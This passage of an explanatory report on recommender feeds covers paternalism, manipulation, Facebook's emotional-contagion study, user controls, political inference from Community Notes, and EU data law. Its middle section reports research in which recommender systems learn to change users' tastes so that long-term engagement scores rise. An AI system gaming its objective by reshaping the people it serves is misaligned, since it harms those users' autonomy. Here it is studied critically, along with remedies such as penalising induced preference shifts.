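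One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. The system can also record how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, though this is off by default. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had switched it on, or whether unpublished software used the counts. An owner would need a label like this to favour one side, but engineers would also need one to check that the feed was fair.

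A more direct test would be to give the live system the same post twice, changing only one fact. Bekavac and Mayer suggest this for the paid tick. For a suspected boost to the owner's account, the tester would change the author's name and compare both the predicted actions and the final score. If people are more likely to reply to Musk, the predictions and the score will both rise. If the predictions stay the same but the score is 1,000 times higher, someone has added an exception for his account to the scoring.

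## When does ranking for a person's good override their own choices?

An owner who secretly promotes his own posts is using the feed for himself. It is harder to judge a company that changes someone's feed because it believes the change will help that person.

Suppose Anna often watches comedy clips on a video app until two in the morning. The company wants her to sleep, so after 11 p.m. it ranks slow nature films above comedy in her feed. She can still search for the clips, but most nights she gets bored and goes to bed.

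### Autonomy, persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

Autonomy means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two kinds of condition for it: being competent, which includes being able to reason and control oneself, and acting on desires that are one's own. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's own if she also wants to act on it. Suppose Anna wants another clip at 1 a.m. If she wishes she didn't want it, the new ranking helps her do what she prefers on reflection, but if she is happy to stay up, it works against her.

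This test can fail if the app has also shaped her reflective wishes. Anna might approve of the new ranking because the app has shown her a year of videos praising early nights. Some philosophers therefore ask how a person came to have her desires, as well as whether she endorses them.

Persuading someone means giving her reasons and leaving the decision to her. For example, the app could tell Anna that she watched past midnight on five of the last seven nights and offer her a calmer feed.

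Manipulation is usually distinguished from both rational persuasion and coercion, but philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts in a way that gives different verdicts on Anna's app:

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | An example on Anna's app |
|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | She isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware | The company reorders her feed without telling her |
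| Trickery | It leads her into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or another faulty state of mind | The app says there are no new comedy clips |
| Pressure | It makes refusing unpleasant, but not so costly that she has no real choice | The app keeps asking whether she really wants to stay up |

Secretly reordering recommendations is manipulative on the covert account but not necessarily on the other two. None of the accounts fits every case. The covert account, for example, doesn't explain why nagging often counts as manipulation, since people usually notice when someone nags them.

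In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because they believe it will benefit her. A company that promotes nature films because rested users return more often has a commercial motive, so it is not acting paternalistically. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge doesn't meet these conditions either, because its participants had agreed to take part and its main aim was to improve how people treat each other.

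Dworkin also separates weak paternalism, which corrects the means a person chooses, from strong paternalism, which overrides her ends. If Anna wants to be rested for work and misjudges how long she will watch, showing her the calmer feed is weak paternalism. If she knows she will be tired and still prefers the comedy, it is strong paternalism. Weak paternalism is easier to defend, but to practise it a company must know Anna's ends, and most of its information is about what she clicks.

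### When changing people's tastes raises the score

A company might also change Anna's ends without intending to. Suppose its app shows her 70 videos a week. She finishes 60 per cent of cooking videos and 40 per cent of angry political ones, but after a week of political videos she would finish 90 per cent of those.

| Videos shown for four weeks | Finished in week 1 | Finished in weeks 2 to 4 | Total |
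|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 42 | 126 | 168 |
| Politics | 28 | 189 | 217 |

The system will recommend cooking if engineers train it to maximise views this week, but politics if they train it to maximise views over the month, even though nobody has programmed it to make Anna angry.

Most ranking models predict immediate reactions. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have also worked on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

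Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that software can begin to change the data it will later receive, even when its engineers train it to consider only the present. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers, or by changing who its readers are and what they like. The researchers call the second method auto-induced distributional shift.

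The test was a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. In each round, it can defect, which earns half a point more in that round, or cooperate, which earns a full point more in the next. A program trained to consider only the current round should always defect, and under ordinary training the programs did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate started later rounds with a bonus, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. Many populations ended up cooperating, even though each program was still trained only on its current reward. Large populations and frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

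A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best retention. Each version may predict only the next click, but the company is selecting for effects that take months to appear, which could include changes in users' tastes.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news recommender. Seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and how often readers came back depended on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra change in interests appeared only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, which suggests that weak recommenders could not exploit the effect.

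A possible remedy is to rotate the programs among separate groups of users, so that no program benefits from changes it has caused. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple game but did not work in the news simulation.

### Estimating and penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies predict how a new recommender will change people before they release it. Their method has three steps:

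1. Train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose. The model learns to estimate each person's preferences at each moment, and how those preferences change in response to what the person sees.
2. Simulate the same people using the new recommender. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the person's history, updates their preferences and repeats.
3. Compare the result with changes that seem safe. The researchers used two reference points: the preferences people started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random.

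Engineers use a recommender that picks items at random to approximate how a person's tastes would develop "naturally", with nobody steering them. They penalise harmful changes in taste by valuing each chosen item under the person's new, original and natural preferences, then adding up those values.

Anna's earlier vector for the outdoors, cooking and football was (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). In this version of the example, the feed itself raises her outdoors number to 0.7 by showing her trail videos, while random videos would have raised it to 0.3.

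| Video shown | Value under new preferences | Under original ones | Under natural ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Recipe | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 |

The trail video ranks higher on engagement alone, but the recipe ranks higher once the penalty is included. The penalty applies whether or not the change in Anna's preferences was good for her, so it would count against the trail video even if she were delighted to have discovered hiking. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of caution.

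The researchers tested the method on simulated people and wrote the rules that those people's preferences followed. In the table, a short-term ranker maximises the next reaction and a long-term ranker maximises the total over ten steps. All four rankers learned directly from the simulated people.

| Ranker | Engagement | Value under original preferences | Under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
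| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term ranker got the most engagement by making almost everyone's tastes the same. The items these people ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards.

Engineers trained the penalised rankers to increase the total in the last column, so its rise is unsurprising. The loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but the long-term ranker's engagement fell by 30 per cent, which no large platform would consider slight. That left it about 8 per cent below the engagement of the ordinary short-term ranker.

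A real company can't observe its users' mental states directly, so the researchers also tested rankers trained and judged with the model's estimates. The estimates correctly placed the penalised ranker ahead of the unpenalised one. But they gave the unpenalised ranker a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so a company relying on them would have underestimated the harm.

### Has this happened on a real platform?

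Both papers describe simulations designed to reward changing people's tastes. Krueger and colleagues built changes in people's interests into their news simulation, and Carroll and colleagues made simulated people with certain preferences more predictable. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Evidence from real platforms since then is indirect. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions and which accounts people followed. This shows that a feed can change what people want to read, but not that X's software had learned to do so because it raised its score. The sleep campaign studied by Luo and colleagues led people to watch more celebrity videos, but probably because the recommender detected a taste they already had.

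In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site they had built to resemble YouTube. They made recommendations more politically slanted for some people and more balanced for others. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy opinions. However, the experiments were short, and the concern is about the effects of recommendations over months.

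A platform could test whether a ranker trained for long-term engagement changes what people later choose. It could randomly assign some people to that ranker and others to one trained for short-term engagement, then move both groups to the same feed and compare their choices. Any lasting difference would have to come from a change in the people or in the accounts they follow. No platform appears to have published such a test.

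### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their feeds to find out whether emotions spread that way. This is the best-known case of a platform influencing people without meaningful consent, and it did not involve any learned incentive. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock.

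Software classified friends' posts as positive or negative if they contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time people in one group loaded the feed, each positive post had a chance of between 10 and 90 per cent of being left out. Another group had negative posts left out in the same way. Two control groups had the same proportion of posts left out at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own updates.

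| Posts reduced | Change in positive words written | Change in negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change was about one fewer positive word per thousand, and no effect exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers argued that such an effect still mattered at Facebook's size, where it would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

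Hancock's summary in Social Work Today (2014) describes changes in the words people used, which may not match changes in how they felt. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact. The software also counted words without accounting for context, so it would have counted "not happy" as positive.

Most of the dispute was about consent. According to the paper, users had agreed to research by accepting Facebook's data policy. Forbes then reported that Facebook had only added research to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had not given the study a full ethics review, on the grounds that Facebook had collected the data itself.

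*PNAS*, which published the Facebook study, attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that noted questions about informed consent and people's opportunity to opt out. Other editors had faced similar problems before, and *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* (2014) describes the study as unusual mainly for its size and the controversy. Ferrara and Yang had ethical concerns about altering so many feeds, so in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015) they studied the same question on Twitter by observing what people read and wrote. This method avoids the problem of consent but gives weaker evidence of cause, since people choose whom to follow.

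Facebook's defenders made a good case for publishing experiments, but they didn't show that the people in this one had consented. They pointed out that platforms constantly test changes to their feeds and that this test was unusual only because the company published it. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues warned in *Nature* that harsh criticism would drive such research underground.

The experiment was manipulative if manipulation means covert influence, because nobody in it could have known why some posts were missing. It wasn't paternalistic, because Facebook wasn't trying to help the people whose feeds it changed. If the company had acted on the second result by permanently hiding some negative posts to cheer everyone up, its motive would have been kinder, but its users still wouldn't have known why posts were missing.

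### If no ranking is neutral, does a better goal cost any freedom?

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the word "nudge", defend such changes. A nudge influences people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing what the options cost. For example, a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and students will eat more of whatever is there. They argue that since the manager will influence students anyway, she may as well put fruit there.

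A feed has to put some posts first. Ranking by engagement favours posts that provoke replies, and chronological order favours people who post often. If a feed influences its users whatever the company does, choosing a goal that is better for them doesn't seem to reduce their freedom.

This argument answers the common objection that any new goal would interfere with a feed that currently leaves people alone, but it doesn't show that every deliberate choice is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. That doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival misses his interview. Similarly, Twitter had to put somebody's tweets at the top, but that would not have justified multiplying the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000.

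The cafeteria students can see where the fruit is, even if they don't know why it's there, but Anna can't see which posts were moved down or why. Dworkin mentions the view that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew about it. By that standard, a company can find out whether its feed respects Anna's autonomy by telling her what it has changed and seeing whether she objects.

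A nudge can still work when people are told about it. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option was just as effective when people knew that someone had chosen it to influence them. If the same is true of feeds, a platform could disclose its nudges and lose little of their effect. Nobody has shown this for feeds, though, and a reader who learns that her feed is meant to calm her might well seek out arguments instead.

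A cafeteria manager who arranges the food affects a few hundred students, who all see the same shelf and can bring their own lunch. A large platform can show each of a billion people a different ranking and measure which one works best on each of them. If it misjudges what is good for people, it repeats the mistake everywhere at once, and people can't easily leave if their friends stay. No ranking is neutral, so some influence is unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that a platform must have this much.

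People often judge a nudge by its politics. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, which Dworkin also describes, left-leaning people generally supported a nudge when it was illustrated with a liberal cause and opposed it when it was illustrated with a conservative one. Right-leaning people did the reverse. Users are therefore unlikely to trust a company's idea of their good just because the company means well. It matters whether users can refuse that idea and whether they helped choose it.

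### Asking for a feed in plain language

The most direct answer is to let users set the goal themselves. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts requests such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". The system predicts how well each post fits the request and adds that prediction to the value model as another weighted term, as a platform can with survey predictions. Whoever sets the weight decides how much Anna's request counts relative to her past behaviour.

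A language model could judge the fit well, but a platform can't run one on billions of items each time someone types a request. The researchers therefore had language models write sample requests and rate how well films matched them, producing 220,000 examples. They used these to train two smaller models, one that turns a request into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a film. The system compares the two lists the same way a recommender compares a user's vector with a post's. The platform can calculate the films' numbers in advance, so each new request takes only one quick language-model calculation and some arithmetic.

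Because this takes so little computation, a request can affect which items the system retrieves. A tool that only reorders an existing feed can't show Anna a history documentary if the platform never selected one.

The researchers tested CTRL-Rec with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests, in varying order.

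| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "interested" were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests gave people more control without reducing engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate fall. The participants were also film enthusiasts, some recruited through the researchers' contacts, and they could tell which version was new. Choosing a film is an easier case than a social feed, because the language models already had information about most of the films, and people looking for a film usually know roughly what they want.

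### Choosing values from a list

Anna may find it hard to describe a good feed from scratch. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offer a list of 78 values instead, including wisdom, humour, tolerance and restraint. They began with 145 values from six published lists, removed those that a single post can't express, and merged those that usually occurred together.

Alexandria is a browser extension for X. Users give each value they care about a weight between −1 and 1, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses it, from 0 to 2. The extension ranks posts by the weighted sum of these ratings. If Anna gives wisdom a weight of 1 and humour 0.5, a very wise post scores 2 and a very funny one scores 1.

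The extension takes about 70 posts from the "For You" feed and reorders them in five to ten seconds. X's engagement ranking has already selected these posts, so Anna's values determine only their order. The language model matched human raters 81 per cent of the time on whether a value was present.

Ten of 12 people interviewed preferred the full list to a shorter one. In a larger test, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes. Of these, 44 had all 78 values, and they set weights for about half of them on average. Many asked for more knowledge, usefulness and wisdom, and for less spam, though knowing that researchers were watching may have influenced their answers. The study did not check whether they wanted the same things in daily life, such as after a day at work.

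Even a list of values can influence which ones people choose. Alexandria first showed people five values that software had chosen to represent the rest, then recommended others similar to the ones they picked. One of the first five, "Knowledge, Informativeness", was also the value that the most people used (89 per cent). People may simply care about knowledge, but an option's position on a menu influences their choices, just as a post's position in a feed does.

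### Do people use controls, and do they work?

Large platforms now offer simpler versions of these tools. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it has inferred from the Reels they watch and lets them add or remove some. On Threads, Meta's text app, people can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to ask for more or less of something, and the request lasts three days. In late 2025 YouTube began testing a box where people describe the home page they want. These versions mostly change the topics in a feed. Anna can ask for more posts about hiking, but she can't set how much weight the ranking gives a reply.

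Bluesky gives users more power by letting anyone run a feed generator, a program that sends the app a list of posts to display. Other people can add that feed to their home screen. Its creator can rank posts by any goal, so users can choose among goals that Bluesky never considered. Most people will never write a feed generator, though, and those who use someone else's have to trust its creator instead of the company.

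None of these companies appears to have published figures on how many people use the new tools. Cunningham and colleagues heard that only a few per cent of users on most platforms used the older ones.

Some people may ignore controls because they like their feed, but others have learned that the buttons do little. In 2022 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a study of YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers. It compared people whose feedback reached YouTube with people whose feedback Mozilla's extension had blocked:

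| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to block whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers. That policy may be sensible, but YouTube is still overriding what users ask for, supposedly for their own good. One person Kolluri and colleagues interviewed said that after a wrong turn you "wind back up in that same topic space".

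User controls have little effect across a platform when few people use them and each use changes little. If 5 per cent of users pressed "not interested" and each avoided 11 per cent of their unwanted recommendations, the total number of unwanted recommendations on the platform would fall by only about half of 1 per cent. Controls can protect the autonomy of the people who use them, but the default ranking determines what everyone else sees.

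### Choosing the default together

A platform could ask its users to help choose the default. Dworkin describes the view that paternalism is justified if everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. A company can't ask everyone under those conditions, but it could bring together a few hundred randomly chosen users, explain how the feed works, and let them question experts and debate before they vote on the default.

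Meta has held large discussions of this kind. In December 2022 it brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to deliberate about bullying in virtual spaces. They discussed rules of conduct, and Meta kept the final decision. This shows that a company can organise such a process, but not that users would gain control of a ranking formula.

In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented WeBuildAI, a project for an American charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a small model of how they would choose where to send a delivery. For each delivery, the models ranked the possible recipients, and software combined the rankings as votes. This gave participants a say in every recommendation without consulting them each time. A social platform would have millions of participants who disagree much more about what the service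 is for.

The way a platform combines people's answers can change the result. Suppose 60 per cent of users give political posts a weight of −0.5 and 40 per cent give them +1. The average is +0.1, so the default feed would contain slightly more politics, although most people asked for less. The median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, is −0.5.

Averages can also hide how much individuals care about a value. Among the 44 people who had Alexandria's full list, only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight clearly different from zero. A default built from those averages would ignore the other 55, and the few people who care a great deal about some of them would still need working controls.

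Users could also help decide which experiments a platform may run on them. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* (2025) argues for this and cites the emotional-contagion study as an example of missing consent. Facebook could have described that study to a random sample of users beforehand and asked whether they would mind being in it. Objections from most of them would have been a good reason not to go ahead. If most had agreed, Facebook could still have let the others opt out.

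## Do goals other than engagement need more personal data?

Some goals for a feed require a company to know more about its users than optimising for engagement does, and others require less. If Anna wants fewer insults in her feed, the company only has to analyse the posts, but if she wants a feed that makes her less depressed, the company has to find out how depressed she is.

The table compares what a company needs to know for each goal. Special-category data is the EU's term for data on health, politics, religion, sexuality and similar matters, which EU law protects more strictly than other personal data.

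| Goal | Personal data needed | Special-category data | A version that needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A history of clicks, replies and viewing | Often implied by the history | Show everyone what is popular |
| Value according to surveys | The same history, plus some users' answers | Depends on the question | Let people describe the feed they want |
| Well-being | Reports of mood or health over weeks, linked to what each person saw | Health | Study volunteers, then change the feed for everyone |
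| Bridging | The past votes of everyone who votes on posts | Political opinions | Score the words of the post |
| Diversity of exposure | The topics and political side a person usually reads | Political opinions | Give everyone the same mix |
| Fairness between groups | Which group each author or user belongs to | Ethnicity, religion or sexuality | Measure the gap among volunteers |
| Long-term retention | A record of visits over months under one identity | None directly | Compare the averages of two test groups |

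A company can often limit the most sensitive questions to a small group of volunteers. For example, it could ask a few thousand people about their mood over several weeks to learn whether a type of video worsens it and, if so, rank such videos lower for everyone. But to hide diet videos only from people with eating disorders, the company has to know or guess who those people are.

Fairness raises a similar problem. Suppose a platform shows strangers 12 per cent of one ethnic group's posts and 10 per cent of another's. By the usual rule of thumb for sample size, the platform could detect the difference using one post from each of about 3,900 volunteers per group. But to correct it author by author, the platform would need to know every author's ethnicity.

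Designers who want to broaden people's political reading often start by working out each person's political position. *Random Walks with Erasure* (2021) places social media users on a left-right scale based on what they share during political events, then uses their positions to vary its recommendations. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) goes into more detail, representing a reader's leanings on separate topics and recommending news from people who lean differently. This method can find which views are missing from someone's reading, but it has to build a fuller profile of their politics to do so.

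### How bridging can reveal someone's politics

X's software uses people's ratings of Community Notes to infer their user factors, the numbers that place them on either side of the main disagreement among raters. X never asks them how they vote.

A new rater starts near zero, so the software treats them as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes, as *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains. With the model's other numbers fixed, the estimate is:

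user factor = sum of (note factor × unexplained rating) / (sum of squared note factors + penalty)

The unexplained part of a rating is what the average and the intercepts don't account for. If Anna's true position is +0.8, every note she rates has a factor of 0.1, and the penalty is 0.03 (the value in X's published code), the unexplained part of each rating is 0.08. Her estimated position would be 0.20 after one rating, 0.62 after ten and 0.75 after fifty. Real ratings are less consistent, so early estimates would be rougher.

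These numbers correspond closely to politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that the scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. In the United States, 95.0 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6 per cent of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Contributors' own factors correlated at 0.744 with the political leaning of the news outlets they cited.

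X publishes the ratings so that outsiders can check the system, but outsiders can also use them to estimate the factors. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) estimated them for 1.07 million raters in about three hours on a single graphics processor. The public files identify raters by codes instead of names, but X can connect a code to an account. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) instead estimates raters' leanings by checking whether they consistently defend one party's authors and attack the other's. It describes the resulting score as a proxy for bias, not a measure of declared beliefs, and finds that the most active raters tend to be the most polarised.

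Improving a bridging system might mean inferring more about its users. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second scale, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. Still, Andreou and Sirivianos want bridging models to allow for more than one divide, and for each extra divide the system would infer another trait about every rater.

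Bridging requires this information only from people who vote. X shows a published note to everyone, so Anna could read notes without the software estimating her position. But a platform that ranked whole feeds by counting likes from both sides would have to estimate a position for nearly everyone who likes posts.

Engagement feeds have this problem too. *Bridging Systems* (2023) points out that the vectors in ordinary recommenders summarise people's behaviour and, by implication, their opinions and worldview. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2021) notes that others can infer sensitive traits from behaviour alone and use them to link one person's accounts on different sites. But an engagement model spreads information about a person's politics across hundreds of numbers, while a bridging model puts much of it in one number that anyone with access can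 read.

### When does an inference count as sensitive data?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveals someone's political opinions, health or other special-category information unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and facts that people have plainly made public themselves, such as a politician's party.

The EU's Court of Justice decided how far this protection extends to inferences in case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people to declare their private interests and provided for the declarations to be published on an ethics commission's website. The declarations included details of the person's spouse or partner, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data*. A national court asked whether a partner's name was sensitive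 data, since readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it.

The Court of Justice said that it was. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a name is not sensitive in itself, but publishing it indirectly revealed information that is. The protection covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. In its 2023 judgment against Meta, the court added that the ban applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it.

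A user factor seems to fit this description. X could not avoid the rule by arguing that the factor only predicts ratings, or that it misplaces some people. But if any data that can be used to guess someone's politics is sensitive, almost every viewing history is too, since a model can make some guess about Anna's politics from her trail videos. A court might treat such weak evidence differently from a number that tracks party politics as closely as the Community Notes factor does, but no court appears to have ruled on a bridging model.

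If the factor is special-category data, explicit consent is the obvious way to use it. That is feasible for Community Notes because its contributors sign up. It would be much harder for a feed that estimates factors from everyone's likes, because the feed couldn't count the likes of people who refuse, and the remaining users might no longer represent both sides.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

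Two further principles apply even to data that isn't sensitive. Purpose limitation means a company may collect personal data only for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. If Anna reports her mood so that a platform can show her calmer posts, the platform can't simply reuse her answer to sell ads. Data minimisation means the company may use only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.

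*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) argues that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to be a lawful purpose, and questions whether personalisation can be a lawful purpose at all. Predicting whether Anna will call a video worth her time is a more specific purpose, and the company could test how much of her history it needs to do so.

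Data minimisation doesn't always mean collecting less, because the data must also be adequate. Biega and colleagues point out that accurate results for under-represented groups may require more data. The principle also doesn't determine which goal a company should choose. Mood reports are unnecessary for predicting clicks but may be necessary for improving mood. Aiming to improve users' wellbeing can therefore justify more intrusive collection than aiming for clicks.

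EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, calls most advertising based on profiling and real-time auctions "structurally incompatible" with both principles. This claim is hard for outsiders to test because most platforms haven't shown publicly which parts of a user's history their recommendations need.

### The ban on sensitive ad targeting

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further for advertising. Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special-category data. Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* describes this as an absolute ban because it applies even if the user consents. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which the board adopted for public consultation, take the same view, according to PPC Land's *European Data Protection Board clarifies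 DSA compliance for marketers*.

The ban covers ads but not ordinary posts. With Anna's explicit consent, a platform could therefore estimate her politics to find posts that both sides like, but it could not use the same estimate to target ads, even if she agreed. The platform would have to keep the two uses apart, and outsiders would struggle to check that it had.

Advertisers may not need the estimate anyway. Tools such as Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max choose much of the audience by predicting who will respond. Suppose 5 per cent of a million users have diabetes and a company wants to advertise glucose meters to 10,000 people. A random 10,000 would include about 500 people with diabetes. If software selected likely buyers instead, the 10,000 might include 8,000 people with diabetes, even though nobody selected "diabetes" and the system has no such label.

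The American advertising watchdog Check My Ads told EU authorities in December 2025 that such tools may circumvent the restrictions because an algorithm, not a person, selects the audience, PPC Land reported. It also warned that proposed changes to the GDPR could let large platforms reclassify behavioural data as non-personal and avoid the rules altogether.

The Court of Justice's approach to inference supports the watchdog, since data that picks out people with diabetes this reliably is liable to reveal their illness. A platform could answer that its software profiles buyers rather than patients, and that parents and carers buy glucose meters too. Article 26(3) sets no threshold for how closely a prediction must track a sensitive trait before it counts as using one. Unless regulators set one, a platform could formally comply with the ban and still deliver ads to much the same people. Meta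 could also do this while keeping its promise not to choose ads based on what people tell its chatbot about their health, because their other behaviour may be enough.

Regulators could check whether a company is using sensitive data indirectly by asking volunteers to disclose their health conditions, then comparing the ads they see with the ads shown to everyone else. The check would therefore require collecting some sensitive data from the volunteers.

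### How much history does a recommender need?

Biega and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on data minimisation in recommenders, using about 170,000 film ratings by 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. Software kept the full histories of 70 per cent of the people and only a few random ratings from each of the others. It then predicted how the others had rated different films.

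The researchers tested two methods. Nearest neighbours finds people who gave similar ratings and averages their ratings. Matrix factorisation works much like the Community Notes model, but with 30 factors per person instead of one. The table gives the typical error in stars, where ratings range from 0.5 to 5.

| Ratings kept per person | Share withheld | Error with nearest neighbours | Error with matrix factorisation |
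|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| All | 0% | 0.92 | 0.82 |

With matrix factorisation, withholding 90 per cent of the ratings raised the error by only 3 per cent. The order of each person's top ten films hardly changed even when the software had only one rating.

These averages hid large losses for some people. Biega and colleagues conclude that people whom a system already serves badly would lose most, but their finding that errors grew most for people whose predictions had been most accurate suggests the opposite. They could explain little of the variation by people's characteristics, so a company could not easily tell in advance who would be harmed.

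The experiment also depended on other people's data, because the software had learned from the complete histories of 70 per cent of users. It might have done much worse if everyone had kept most of their ratings private. It was also predicting opinions of films that people had already chosen to rate. When Alibaba had the harder task of choosing among millions of products without personal data, the share of recommendations that people clicked on fell by three-quarters.

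Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, set a quality target for each person instead of an average for everyone. Their software removed items from a person's history while the recommendations still met the target, or added items until they did. They tested two recommenders on two collections of film ratings and one of song plays. EASE learns how strongly interest in each item predicts interest in every other, and ItemKNN uses simpler measures of similarity. The table gives the smallest share of people's histories that met the target.

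| Collection | EASE, 98% of full quality | ItemKNN, 98% of full quality | EASE, full quality | ItemKNN, full quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix films | 49% | 27% | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens films | 61% | 16% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Songs | 67% | 49% | 97.8% | 88.2% |

A company can discard between a third and five-sixths of the data if it accepts a 2 per cent loss of quality, but it needs almost all of the data to keep full quality. With the EASE algorithm on the Netflix film data, the last 2 per cent of quality required about half of the history.

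These figures make "necessary" difficult to define in law. ItemKNN can work with less data, but on Netflix it made worse recommendations with complete histories than EASE made with half of them. A regulator would have to decide whether a company may choose the better model and then claim to need the extra data. People with long histories could usually do without a larger share of their data. But needs also varied widely among people with similar amounts of data, so a single limit would allow too much data for some and too little for others.

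The procedure also starts with the whole history, so it would help a company delete data it already has, but it doesn't show how to avoid collecting that data. For EASE on Netflix, the software ran the recommender about 6,300 times per person to find which films it could ignore.

Both experiments measured how well software predicts what people watch, play or like. Neither tested how much data a company needs to predict what people will value on reflection, to improve their well-being, or to recognise agreement between political sides. A company may need more history for these goals, because the signals for them are rarer and noisier than clicks.

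### Ranking by content alone

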